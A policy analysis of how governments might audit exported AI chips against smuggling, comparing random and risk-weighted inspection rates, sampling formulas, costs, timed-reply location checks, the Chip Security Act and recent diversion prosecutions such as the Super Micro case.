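The trade in AI chips has shifted too. Singapore and Malaysia, two early smuggling routes, took action in 2025, and the November 2026 rule also lists Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as risky destinations. An agency that watched only Singapore and Malaysia would miss any smugglers who moved elsewhere in response to the earlier measures, though the longer list doesn't prove that any did.

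Smugglers can also avoid checks by staying below a threshold. If auditors check every order of 100 servers or more, a buyer can place two orders of 50. Bank customers do the same when they split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. If auditors give every order some chance of a check, buyers cannot be sure of avoiding one by keeping their orders small.

Importers may also work out how the score behaves by studying which shipments officers select. To guard against this, one version of Kim and colleagues' system switches its exploratory checks from targeted to random selection when the model's recent results are poor. This version did about as well as the simpler mixtures, but the test did not include importers trying to outwit it, so it could not show whether the safeguard works against them.

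### Lotteries weighted by risk

A weighted lottery combines score and chance in a single draw, so any site can be picked but riskier sites are more likely to be. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* proposes a version in which the chance of selection is proportional to the predicted probability of fraud. If three sites have predicted probabilities of 30, 10 and 1 percent and the agency can visit only one, their chances of selection are about 73, 24 and 2 percent.

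The next table uses the same 1,000 data centres and the same score, which flags 61 sites, 12 of them violators. The other 8 violators are among the 939 unflagged sites. The agency can make 50 visits.

| Visits to flagged sites | Visits to other sites | Chance of a visit, flagged | Chance of a visit, others | Violators visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 82% | 0% | 9.8 |
| 45 | 5 | 74% | 0.5% | 8.9 |
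| 40 | 10 | 66% | 1.1% | 8.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 49% | 2.1% | 6.1 |

A lottery weighted by risk would on average produce the row with 20 visits to other sites, because a flagged site is about 23 times as likely to be a violator. The agency would then miss more than a third of the violators it could have reached, which is a lot for a small programme. With only two groups of sites, a weighted lottery is no different from splitting the visits between them. It becomes more useful when scores vary widely, since a site just below the threshold then has a much higher chance of a visit than one with no warning signs.

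The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a weighted lottery to choose which ordinary chemical plants to inspect among those a government could misuse to make weapons. Under its verification annex, the treaty's inspectorate picks plant sites at random, for instance with specially designed software. The weighting factors include an even geographical spread of inspections and what the inspectorate knows about each site and its activities. Member states may also make proposals, on terms they must agree among themselves.

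The treaty caps the number of these inspections a country has to accept each year at three plus 5 percent of its declared sites in the relevant categories, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 100 such sites can receive at most 8 inspections, while one with 1,000 can receive at most 20. A site in the first country can therefore face up to four times the chance of a visit. A similar cap for data centres would favour the countries with the most computing power, where an agreement on AI would need the most checks.

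An agency can still estimate the base rate from a weighted lottery if it records each site's chance of selection. A violation found at a site with a 2 percent chance of selection counts as about 50 such sites. But in a small programme, one such finding would raise the estimate from 0 to 50 violators, so the estimate would vary widely from year to year.

### Setting the random share

An agency should work out what each purpose requires before it sets a percentage. To measure the base rate, it needs a number of random checks equal to about 3 divided by the highest base rate it is willing to overlook. To deter violations, it needs a minimum chance of inspection for each kind of site, based on what violators there could gain and lose. To improve its score, it needs enough random checks to notice when violators change their methods.

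With 50 visits a year and 1,000 sites, the agency cannot meet all three requirements. Five random visits to unflagged sites would give each site a 0.5 percent chance of a visit, which is enough to deter the cloud company in the example but not the reseller. If all five visits found no violations, the agency would still learn almost nothing about the base rate. Remote location checks on randomly drawn chips would measure the base rate better, at least for violations that involve moving the chips.

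Five random visits can still show that the agency's score is missing something. If the score works as assumed, fewer than 1 percent of unflagged sites are violators, so the chance of finding any in five visits is about 4 percent. A single violation at a randomly chosen site would therefore be good reason to review the score and double the random share. A clean year would not be grounds for cutting that share, because the agency should expect five clean visits even if all 8 unflagged violators are still there.

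A random share of 10 percent is a sensible starting point. At that share, the agency in the example misses about one of the ten violators it would otherwise reach, and 10 percent falls within the range that worked in the customs experiments. An agency with more visits than flagged sites can use a larger share, because its extra visits would otherwise go to low-scoring sites. Random visits also give informants some protection, since a firm can't be sure that a visit followed a tip-off.

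The random share will shrink unless the agency protects it. A manager with a promising lead will be tempted to cancel a random visit to a site that looks harmless. The agency should therefore draw the sites from its whole list before the year begins, keep the draw secret, and let nobody waive or replace a visit because the site looks safe.

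## How many audits are enough

The chance that random inspections detect smuggling depends on the number of smuggled items as well as the share inspected, which is the figure people usually give. If officers open 2 percent of containers at random and only one holds contraband, they have a 2 percent chance of opening it. CNAS's random inspections would cover a much smaller share of AI chips, 229 in a million. But if smugglers had taken 10,000 of those chips, the inspections would have a 90 percent chance of detecting it, because checking any one of the 10,000 would reveal the smuggling.

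*Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a plant inspection standard issued under the International Plant Protection Convention, shows what goes wrong when an agency samples a fixed percentage of every consignment. One table compares a 2 percent sample with a sample of the right size, assuming that pests have infested a tenth of each consignment.

| Units in the consignment | Units in a 2% sample | Chance that a 2% sample finds the pest | Units needed for a 95% chance |
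|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 19% | 25 |
| 300 | 6 | 47% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 88% | 28 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 99.8% | 29 |

With a fixed percentage, inspectors check too little of a small consignment and more than they need to of a large one.

### Deriving the CNAS formula

Let *S* be the number of chips on the registry, *N* the number of them that smugglers have taken, and *p* the confidence the agency wants. As with random visits to sites, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *N*/*S*)^*n*. The agency wants this chance to be no more than 1 − *p*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives:

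*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 of a million chips are missing and the required confidence is 90 percent, *n* is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229. The IPPC's table for plant pests lists the same number for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent infestation in a large consignment.

CNAS wants that confidence for every six-month period, which takes about 460 checks a year, rounded up to 500. With 10 million chips and the same 10,000 missing, the formula gives about 2,300 checks per half-year, or 4,600 a year, which CNAS rounds to 5,000. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), which presented an earlier version of the idea, also estimated that 5,000 checks a year would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling thousands of chips.

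When *N* is small compared with *S*, the formula is close to *n* = 2.3 × *S*/*N*. An agency that wants to detect a fixed number of missing chips must check the same percentage of the stock however large it becomes, so its workload grows with the stock. An agency that wants to detect the loss of a fixed share of the stock, such as 1 percent, needs 229 checks whether there are a million chips or a hundred million.

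The stock of exported chips has grown a lot since 2023, when CNAS put it at about a million. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent would be about 4 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is smaller, since one new chip can equal several H100s, but the computing power sold each quarter is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a programme that starts in 2027 should plan for several million chips.

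### Choosing the smallest diversion to catch

The number of checks depends heavily on *N*, which is a policy choice. CNAS suggests using the size of a large AI training cluster as a guide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends random audits on similar grounds, arguing that training a leading model takes so many chips that auditors would probably find evidence of diversion without checking every chip or seller.

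There are good reasons to choose a smaller *N*. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could train one model across many separate clusters of 5,000 chips, and halving *N* to 5,000 doubles the number of checks. Just 760 H100s are enough to reach the November threshold, and detecting that many missing from a million chips would take about 3,000 checks per half-year. CNAS would like to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. To detect 100 missing chips in a million, its programme would need about 46,000 checks a year, more than the 30,000 it was designed to handle.

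Of the twelve alleged or admitted cases of diversion that Epoch AI lists, only three reach the threshold of 10,000 chips, but those three account for about 140,000 of the 157,000 chips on the list. If each case had been the only smuggling in a stock of a million chips, 229 checks would have had a 72 percent chance of detecting the case of 5,600 chips, a 42 percent chance for the case of 2,400, and a 9 percent chance for the case of 400. This suggests that the CNAS rate is suited to finding the large cases that make up most of the smuggled volume, but would miss many smaller smugglers.

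The formula also counts missing chips regardless of who took them. If 20 smugglers have each taken 500, the agency still has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, but 229 checks will on average lead it to only two of the 20. This matters because the agency no longer needs a random sample to learn that large-scale smuggling exists. If the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate were all on a registry of 10 million, 49 random checks would have a 90 percent chance of turning up at least one. An agency that wants to find the smugglers should set *N* at the size of a single operation it cannot tolerate.

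The formula can also be turned round, to show what an agency can catch with the staff it has:

*N* = *S* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*))

If a tenth of BIS's 1,500 yearly end-use checks went to AI chips and each confirmed one chip drawn at random, BIS would check 75 chips per half-year. In a stock of 10 million chips, that would give it a 90 percent chance of detecting a diversion only if about 300,000 chips or more were diverted. If BIS devoted all 1,500 checks to AI chips, that threshold would fall to about 31,000.

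### When the registry is incomplete or inspections fail

CNAS's calculation assumes that every missing chip is on the registry. If only a tenth of them are, the agency is looking for 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, and it needs 2,300 checks instead of 229.

It also assumes that an inspection of a missing chip always reveals that the chip is missing. A smuggler might present a replica or a false serial number, or an inspector might be careless. Let *d* be the detection probability. A single check now uncovers a violation with probability *d* × *N*/*S*, so the formula becomes:

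*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *dN*/*S*)

| Detection probability | Checks per half-year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 229 |
| 80% | 287 |
| 50% | about 460 |
| 10% | about 2,300 |
| 0% | No number is enough |

IPPC uses the same correction and advises inspectors not to assume that they detect every infestation.

The probability of detection could realistically be near zero. In the Super Micro case, the Department of Justice alleges that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say the same replicas later fooled a Commerce Department audit. If so, more audits of that kind would not have helped.

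An average value of *d* can hide such a case. A detection probability of 50 percent might mean that inspectors overlook any given violation half the time, so a second visit may well find what the first missed. It might also mean that half the missing chips belong to smugglers whose disguise always works. With 460 checks, the agency would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one violation in either case, but in the second it would catch only the smugglers without a disguise. Before adding checks, an agency should therefore find out why its inspections fail, for instance by planting replica chips and seeing which ones inspectors miss.

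The same mathematics applies to checks on how owners use their chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the owner's records. In the paper's formula, *N* is the smallest number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run in the time available, and *d* is the chance that a chip has saved at least one fingerprint. If a chip saves one every ten days on average and inspectors look back over 30 days, *d* is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent.

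The paper calculates how many checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run. If an owner has 100,000 chips, catching a run that needs 82 H100s for a year takes about 3,000 checks, while catching one that needs 4,030 H100s takes only 60. Catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere among 10 million faster chips would take about 232,000 checks a year worldwide. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The calculation depends on chips that log their own activity, and it gives no estimate for the many other uses of a chip.

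### When all the missing chips belong to one site

CNAS samples individual chips, so the formula gives the same result whether the missing chips come from one company or a hundred. But an agency that sends people to data centres may prefer to sample sites, and then how the missing chips are distributed matters a great deal.

The table gives the chance of visiting at least one site with missing chips in a country with a million chips at 1,000 sites. In one version, all 10,000 missing chips are missing from a single large site. In the other, they are missing from 100 small sites with 100 chips each. Drawing "by size" means that a site with twice as many declared chips is twice as likely to be picked in each draw.

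| How the agency draws sites | All missing from one site | Missing from 100 small sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sites, equal chances | 2% | 88% |
| 20 draws, by size | 18% | 18% |
| 229 sites, equal chances | 23% | Almost 100% |
| 229 draws, by size | 90% | 90% |

Drawing by size gives the same result in both columns, which matches the formula's. The method is easy to carry out because the agency only has to draw a serial number from the registry and visit the site where that chip should be. Large sites will sometimes come up twice, so 229 draws take fewer than 229 trips. A smuggler cannot lower the risk of being caught by concentrating or spreading out the missing chips. An agency that fears both small shell companies and one large diverter could divide its visits between the two methods.

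Plant inspectors face a milder form of this problem. The IPPC says that clustering always lowers the chance of finding a pest, but considers the effect small in most cases. Chip auditors cannot assume the effect is small, because so much of the known volume comes from a few large cases.

The visit must also be able to reveal that chips are missing. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes a hypothetical scheme in which smugglers run real cloud companies as fronts. Each front buys about 8,000 chips a year, sends 80 percent of them to China and rents out the rest. An inspector who only tours the hall will see working servers and paying customers. An inspector who picks one chip at random from the front's purchases and asks to see it has an 80 percent chance of picking a missing one. With three chips, the chance that at least one is missing is over 99 percent.

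*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends this kind of sampling within a visit. Inspectors would choose chips by their identifiers, and the operator would have to give access to them. How many they should choose depends on what share of the site's stock might be replicas. According to the IPPC's tables, an inspector in a hall of 1,000 servers should examine 57 for a 95 percent chance of finding a replica if 5 percent are replicas, and 258 if 1 percent are. In a hall of 100 servers with 5 percent replicas, the inspector should examine 45.

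### What 70 inspections a month would achieve

Grunewald's estimate of 70 inspections a month per million chips, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), starts from visits to sites. Its target is a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. If *m* is the chance of detection in one month, the chance of escaping for six months is (1 − *m*)^6, which has to equal 5 percent:

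*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

Each month's 70 inspections must have a 39 percent chance of exposing the diversion. If each inspection confirmed only one chip, the chance would be 70 in a million, or 0.007 percent. To reach 39 percent, the inspections together have to cover about 393,000 chips a month, or 5,600 per visit. Each visit would cover that many if the million chips were spread evenly across about 180 data centres.

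Real data centres vary in size, so the estimate depends on visiting larger sites more often. The result is also sensitive to how concentrated the chips are. In the earlier example of a country with a million chips, 100 large sites held 700,000 and 900 small ones held 300,000. Choosing sites in proportion to their chip counts would send 49 of the 70 monthly visits to the large sites and 21 to the small ones.

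| Kind of site | Chance of a visit in one month | Chance of a visit within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Large (7,000 chips each) | 49% | 98% |
| Small (about 330 chips each) | 2.3% | 13% |
| Average over all chips | 35% | 73% |

The same 70 inspections therefore reach an average of only 73 percent in this country, well short of 95. At a small site, a chip has only a 13 percent chance of a visit in half a year. Grunewald and Fist think that smugglers mostly buy through small companies, so the chips most likely to be smuggled probably have a lower chance of inspection than "a random chip". An agency that adopts the IAPS rate should ask for a separate detection chance for small sites.

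A visit must also be able to detect one missing chip among thousands. Grunewald describes an inspection in which the auditor counts the servers, compares the total with the expected number, and examines a few closely. The count would reveal an empty rack, but examining only a few servers would probably miss one replica among 700.

### What the two programmes cost

The IAPS estimate of $2.5 million a year for 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, works out at about $3,000 per inspection. The CNAS programme costs more in total and spends the money differently.

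| | CNAS, 1 million chips | CNAS, 10 million chips | IAPS, 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one inspection covers | One chip | One chip | One site |
| Inspections a year | 500 | 5,000 | 840 |
| Cost a year | $10.9 million | $11.8 million | $2.5 million |
| Cost per inspection | $22,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 |
| Cost per chip in the stock | $10.90 | $1.18 | $2.50 |

Under the CNAS scheme, owners would send chips to US government offices, and each additional check would cost only $200 in shipping and staff time. Besides salaries, at $300,000 per employee, the fixed costs include $800,000 a year for a stock of replacement chips and $120,000 for cameras and scanners. Most of the fixed costs are for capacity that the programme would not use at first. Schneider, Fist and Heim had estimated that 5,000 checks would cost under $5 million a year, less than half the figure that CNAS published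 three months later, so neither estimate should be treated as precise.

If the IAPS cost rises in proportion to the stock, the CNAS programme becomes cheaper than the IAPS one at about 4.5 million chips. But the CNAS programme would still be checking for the loss of 10,000 chips, while the IAPS programme is meant to detect much smaller losses.

The IAPS figure also leaves out government supervision. Grunewald expects BIS to need 6 to 14 full-time staff to accredit and oversee the private auditors. At CNAS's $300,000 per employee, they would cost $1.8 million to $4.2 million a year, possibly more than the inspections. The $3,000 per visit also has to cover the auditor's travel as well as the work on site. If a visit cost $10,000 instead, the total would rise to $8.4 million. That is still less than 0.02 percent of the cost of a million chips, so expense is a weak objection to random visits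 as long as importers pay.

Finding enough people may be harder. For 4 million chips, the IAPS rate would require 3,360 visits a year, more than twice as many as the end-use checks BIS now makes for all controlled goods. The bureau has one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also published by IAPS, Avellar instead concludes from these constraints that visits are too laborious for routine use and should be reserved for high-risk exports. Remote location checks would come first, and an odd result would trigger a video inspection or a visit. This would suit small sites best, since a remote check costs little even where there are few chips. But such checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so the agency would still need some random visits to addresses where buyers say they are storing chips.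 Grunewald's programme would also require a system for accrediting auditors, which did not exist as of July 2026.

### A container passes once, but a data centre stays

Customs officers have one chance to stop a container, before it leaves the port. If they open 2 percent at random, each bad container has a 98 percent chance of getting through. A data centre with missing chips stays on the list, so auditors can draw it again each month. With a 2 percent chance of a visit each month, they have a 22 percent chance of reaching it within a year and a 70 percent chance within five years.

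This is why a low audit rate can work well for a standing stock but poorly for a flow. Clean results from CNAS's checks also add up over time. If 10,000 chips in a million are missing, the chance that all the checks from two half-years come back clean is only 1 percent.

The contrast is weaker for repeat smugglers. Someone who sends one container of contraband a month also faces a 22 percent chance of being caught within a year. When officers catch a repeat offender, they can often trace earlier shipments, which is one reason Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chips than for some other smuggled goods. But catching a container stops the goods, whereas an auditor who finds an empty rack has usually arrived after the chips have reached China and can only cut off the buyer's future supply.

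Some violations at a data centre are brief, like a container's passage through customs. If a forbidden customer rents chips for one month, the 39 percent monthly chance in the IAPS estimate applies only once, unless the operator's logs preserve the evidence.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, considered an inspector who knows that exactly one item is bad, such as a container on a ship, but may fail to recognise it. If the inspector can look at each item only once, even a full search can miss the bad one. With a detection probability of 80 percent, this happens in one search in five. If the inspector can return to the same items, and failures are independent, the search eventually succeeds.

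Their results also show how to spread repeat visits. Suppose one of 100 sites is a violator. Ten risky sites each have a 5 percent chance of being the violator, and the other 90 share the remaining 50 percent equally, so each risky site is nine times as likely to be the violator as each of the others. The table gives the average number of visits until the auditor finds the violator, if inspections never miss a violation.

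| How the auditor chooses | Average visits needed |
|---|---|
| Lottery with equal chances, repeats allowed | 100 |
| Lottery with chances in proportion to risk, repeats allowed | 100 |
| Lottery with chances in proportion to the square root of risk, repeats allowed | 80 |
| In order of risk, visiting each site only once | 30.5 |

A lottery that selects sites in proportion to their risk does no better here than one that gives every site an equal chance, because it keeps sending the auditor back to risky sites already found clean. Using the square root of the risk reduces these repeat visits by giving a risky site three times the chance of an ordinary one instead of nine times. Keeping track of which sites were clean avoids far more of them. An auditor of data centres still has to revisit sites, because a clean site may break the rules later and a fixed order is easy to predict. But the agency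 can lower a site's chance of selection for a few months after a thorough, clean visit, though never to zero.

### Audit numbers for several goals

The table gives the number of random checks needed for a 90 percent chance of success. For chips, the agency wants that chance in every six-month period, and it draws from a complete registry of 10 million unless otherwise noted.

| Goal | Checks a year if inspections never fail | Checks a year if they miss half of violations |
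|---|---|---|
| Stop one particular container | 90% of all containers | Impossible |
| Notice 10,000 missing chips in 1 million | 460 | 920 |
| Notice 10,000 missing chips | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| Notice 5,000 missing chips | 9,200 | 18,000 |
| Notice 758 missing H100s, the November threshold | 61,000 | 122,000 |
| Notice 100 missing chips | 460,000 | 920,000 |

At 1,000 checks per inspector, physically checking individual chips is practical for catching diversions of about 5,000 chips or more. Catching a diversion of 5,000 would take 9 to 18 inspectors, while catching one at the November threshold would take 61 to 122. To catch diversions that small, an agency would do better to check most chips remotely and send inspectors to the sites with the worst risk scores, while keeping enough random visits to test whether the remote checks are accurate.

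## Carrying out an audit that cannot be staged

An agency can visit enough sites and still find nothing if operators know how to prepare for its inspectors. It therefore has to design the check as carefully as it chooses the sites. Customs services inspect in stages, running cheap checks on many shipments and expensive ones on a few.

### From documents to images to unpacking

At US land borders, CBP officers study manifests, past inspections and intelligence before a vehicle arrives. At the booth, an officer interviews the driver and checks the papers. If something seems wrong, the officer sends the vehicle to a separate area, where colleagues can X-ray it, bring in dogs or inspect hard-to-reach spaces with a videoscope. According to GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025), X-ray images let officers reserve manual searches for vehicles that show an anomaly. A manual search can involve unloading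 the cargo, taking the vehicle apart or drilling into it.

Each low-effort step is mainly useful for choosing cases for the next one. An image may not show whether a dark shape is a package of drugs, but officers can use it to decide which truck to unload and where in the load to look.

Every step can miss violations. If document checks, imaging and unpacking each catch 90 percent of the violations that reach them, together they catch only 73 percent. Unpacking can correct a false alarm from an X-ray, but nobody looks again at a truck that the X-ray has cleared. Early steps should therefore flag doubtful cases rather than clear them.

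In 2020 CBP began placing scanners in front of the booth, so vehicles pass through them before the interview. Benedict (2026) told Congress in *Border Security* that the share of commercial vehicles scanned rose from 16 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 27 percent in 2024. But people have to read the images, and officials at all four field offices with the new layout said they sometimes lacked the staff to use the scanners fully. A system of remote checks on chips would have the same problem. If 1 percent of a million chips failed to respond on a given day, someone would have to sort through 10,000 alerts.

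X-rays also have physical limits. They show shape and density, and at a given energy they can penetrate only a certain thickness of steel, so dense cargo can hide what lies behind it. An X-ray could show that a server crate is empty, but it could not confirm a serial number or show that the chips work.

It is hard to judge how well CBP uses its scanners. In 2015 the agency set three main requirements for them: to be available 95 percent of the time, to inspect all high-risk commercial vehicles and containers, and to maintain full inspection of "targeted" containers, cargo and mail. GAO found in 2025 that CBP had reported results only for availability, which averaged 90 percent in fiscal year 2024. CBP had never clearly defined "high risk" or explained what full inspection of targeted cargo meant, and its officials did not know how the agency had meant to measure either. GAO examined land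 ports, so seaports may differ. CBP agreed to define the requirements, but none of them covers how often officers miss contraband in an image.

An audit agency can avoid this by writing down the risk score that makes a site "high risk" before it promises to visit every such site.

### Four checks on AI chips

Checks on AI chips can follow a similar order.

| Check | Cost | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
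|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Mostly staff time | The declared sale agrees with other records | Whether the records are true |
| Live video | Mostly staff time | The operator can show something that looks like the servers | Where they are, and whether they work |
| Timed reply to a trusted server | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years | The chip is within a certain distance of the server | Who is using it, and where silent chips are |
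| Visit to compare serial numbers | About $3,000 | The selected chips are there that day | Who is using them, and where they will be tomorrow |

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the estimate for timed replies, and Grunewald gives the one for visits. Spread over a million chips and three years, the $1 million for timed replies is about 33 cents per chip per year, compared with $2.50 for Grunewald's programme of visits. Neither programme has run at that scale.

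Only timed replies and physical visits met all of CSET's criteria, which required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, CSET also considered video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip, such as GPS. All of these failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

This assessment counts against two proposals. CNAS would have owners send chips to government offices, but a smuggler might bring one chip back from China to mail in. Avellar would use video to follow up on odd location results, but a smuggler might point the camera at someone else's servers.

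Video can still help an agency decide which sites to visit first. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 sites break the rules. Timed replies flag 18 of the violators and 98 honest sites, where chips are offline or the network is slow. Inspectors make video calls to all 116. The calls clear 80 honest sites, but also 3 violators with convincing replicas. Inspectors then visit the other 33 sites, at a cost of $99,000, and catch 12 of the 15 violators there, or 80 percent.

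If the agency visited all 116 flagged sites instead, it would catch about 14 violators for $348,000. Each additional violator would cost about $104,000 to catch, which is the price of three or four H100s. That is worth paying if a typical violator has hundreds of chips, so the agency should use video to order the visits, not to cancel any.

### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

A trusted server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so that another computer can't answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so:

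maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply in 3 milliseconds. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, the limit for a round trip over fibre, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Radio links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious agency would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond, but that still puts the chip within 450 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out China.

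A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, or it could be in Malaysia on a congested network. A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it, so the method can confirm that a chip is at its declared location but can only raise suspicion that it is elsewhere.

The trusted servers also have to be in the right places. A data centre in the far north of Thailand would be closer to China than to Bangkok, so an agency using a server in Bangkok could not tell which side of the border the chip was on. A smuggler might also extract the chip's key, or simply keep the chip offline. An agency therefore has to treat a chip's failure to respond as a reason to investigate, even though honest owners also switch chips off.

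These weaknesses matter less if the agency uses timed replies only to choose sites for visits. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location checks would help regulators direct their limited resources to suspicious activity. CSET's researchers also expect the checks to make smuggling more expensive, but say nobody can know how much of it they would deter.

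### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In mid-November 2026, senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

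The draft is broader than the name, which suggests a device on the chip. Companies could comply through inspections of their facilities, their own attestations or timed replies. An attestation is only paperwork, so a law that accepted it would allow a much weaker check than the two that met CSET's criteria.

Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option without requiring the visits to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can move or replace things beforehand. The Commerce Department would choose which options to accept, so it could add that requirement. It would have up to a year after the Act became law to impose the mechanisms.

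The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and in March 2026 called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to reporters' questions. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account is weaker evidence than a public trial would be. The industry group is right that nobody has tested these checks on a large number of exported chips.

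Nvidia has also said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document in favour of the bill, replies that the Act explicitly forbids such features. But the clause it quotes only stops anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch". It doesn't ban Nvidia from building one. The clause also leaves open whether software that answers location requests could have security flaws.

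### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The department does not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

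Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, known in the case as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million worth went to China.

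Super Micro's compliance team grew suspicious as the orders increased. According to the indictment, as summarised in Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the team then put shipments on hold and began audits, and Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

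The conspirators allegedly displayed non-working dummy servers at an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and reused some of them at a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

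The department describes the December display as "an attempt to pass an inspection" and does not say whether the officer believed it. Fortune reports that the replicas fooled the Commerce audit, which is a stronger claim than the department makes.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men, and they still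 have to prove the case against Liaw and Chang.

If the allegations are true, the group prepared a separate deception for each check.

| What the auditor relied on | How the group allegedly faked it | What would be harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Order papers naming Company-1 as the user | False documents and messages | Evidence of Company-1's own customers and their work |
| Leases for data-centre space | False leases | Records held by the landlord and the power company |
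| A count of labelled servers | Dummies with serial number stickers | Serial numbers read from running chips |
| The auditor's independence | A "friendly" auditor | An auditor chosen by someone outside the sale |

The claim that Company-1 was storing the servers was itself suspicious, because servers in a warehouse earn nothing and lose value as newer models appear. At $250,000 for a server of eight H100s, $2.5 billion would buy about 10,000 servers, whose chips would draw 56 megawatts when running. An auditor who finds a large, expensive stock of servers still in boxes months after delivery should ask when and where the owner will switch them on.

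### The inspectors who worked for the smugglers

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up another network, which had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) states that one defendant, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped organise "sham inspections" to mislead US authorities, but the complaint against Yuan gives a different account.

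In *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent states under oath that an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025 and saw two workers covering the labels on Nvidia products with labels for "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. BIS removed the goods, worth about $30 million. Members of the network, thinking the undercover agent had stolen the goods, offered $1 million for their return but wanted to inspect them before paying.

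Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, allegedly supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. He also agreed to tell them not to mention China. On 27 May the inspectors opened every box and compared the contents with an inventory that included photographs. The network paid the $1 million, and BIS seized the goods the next morning.

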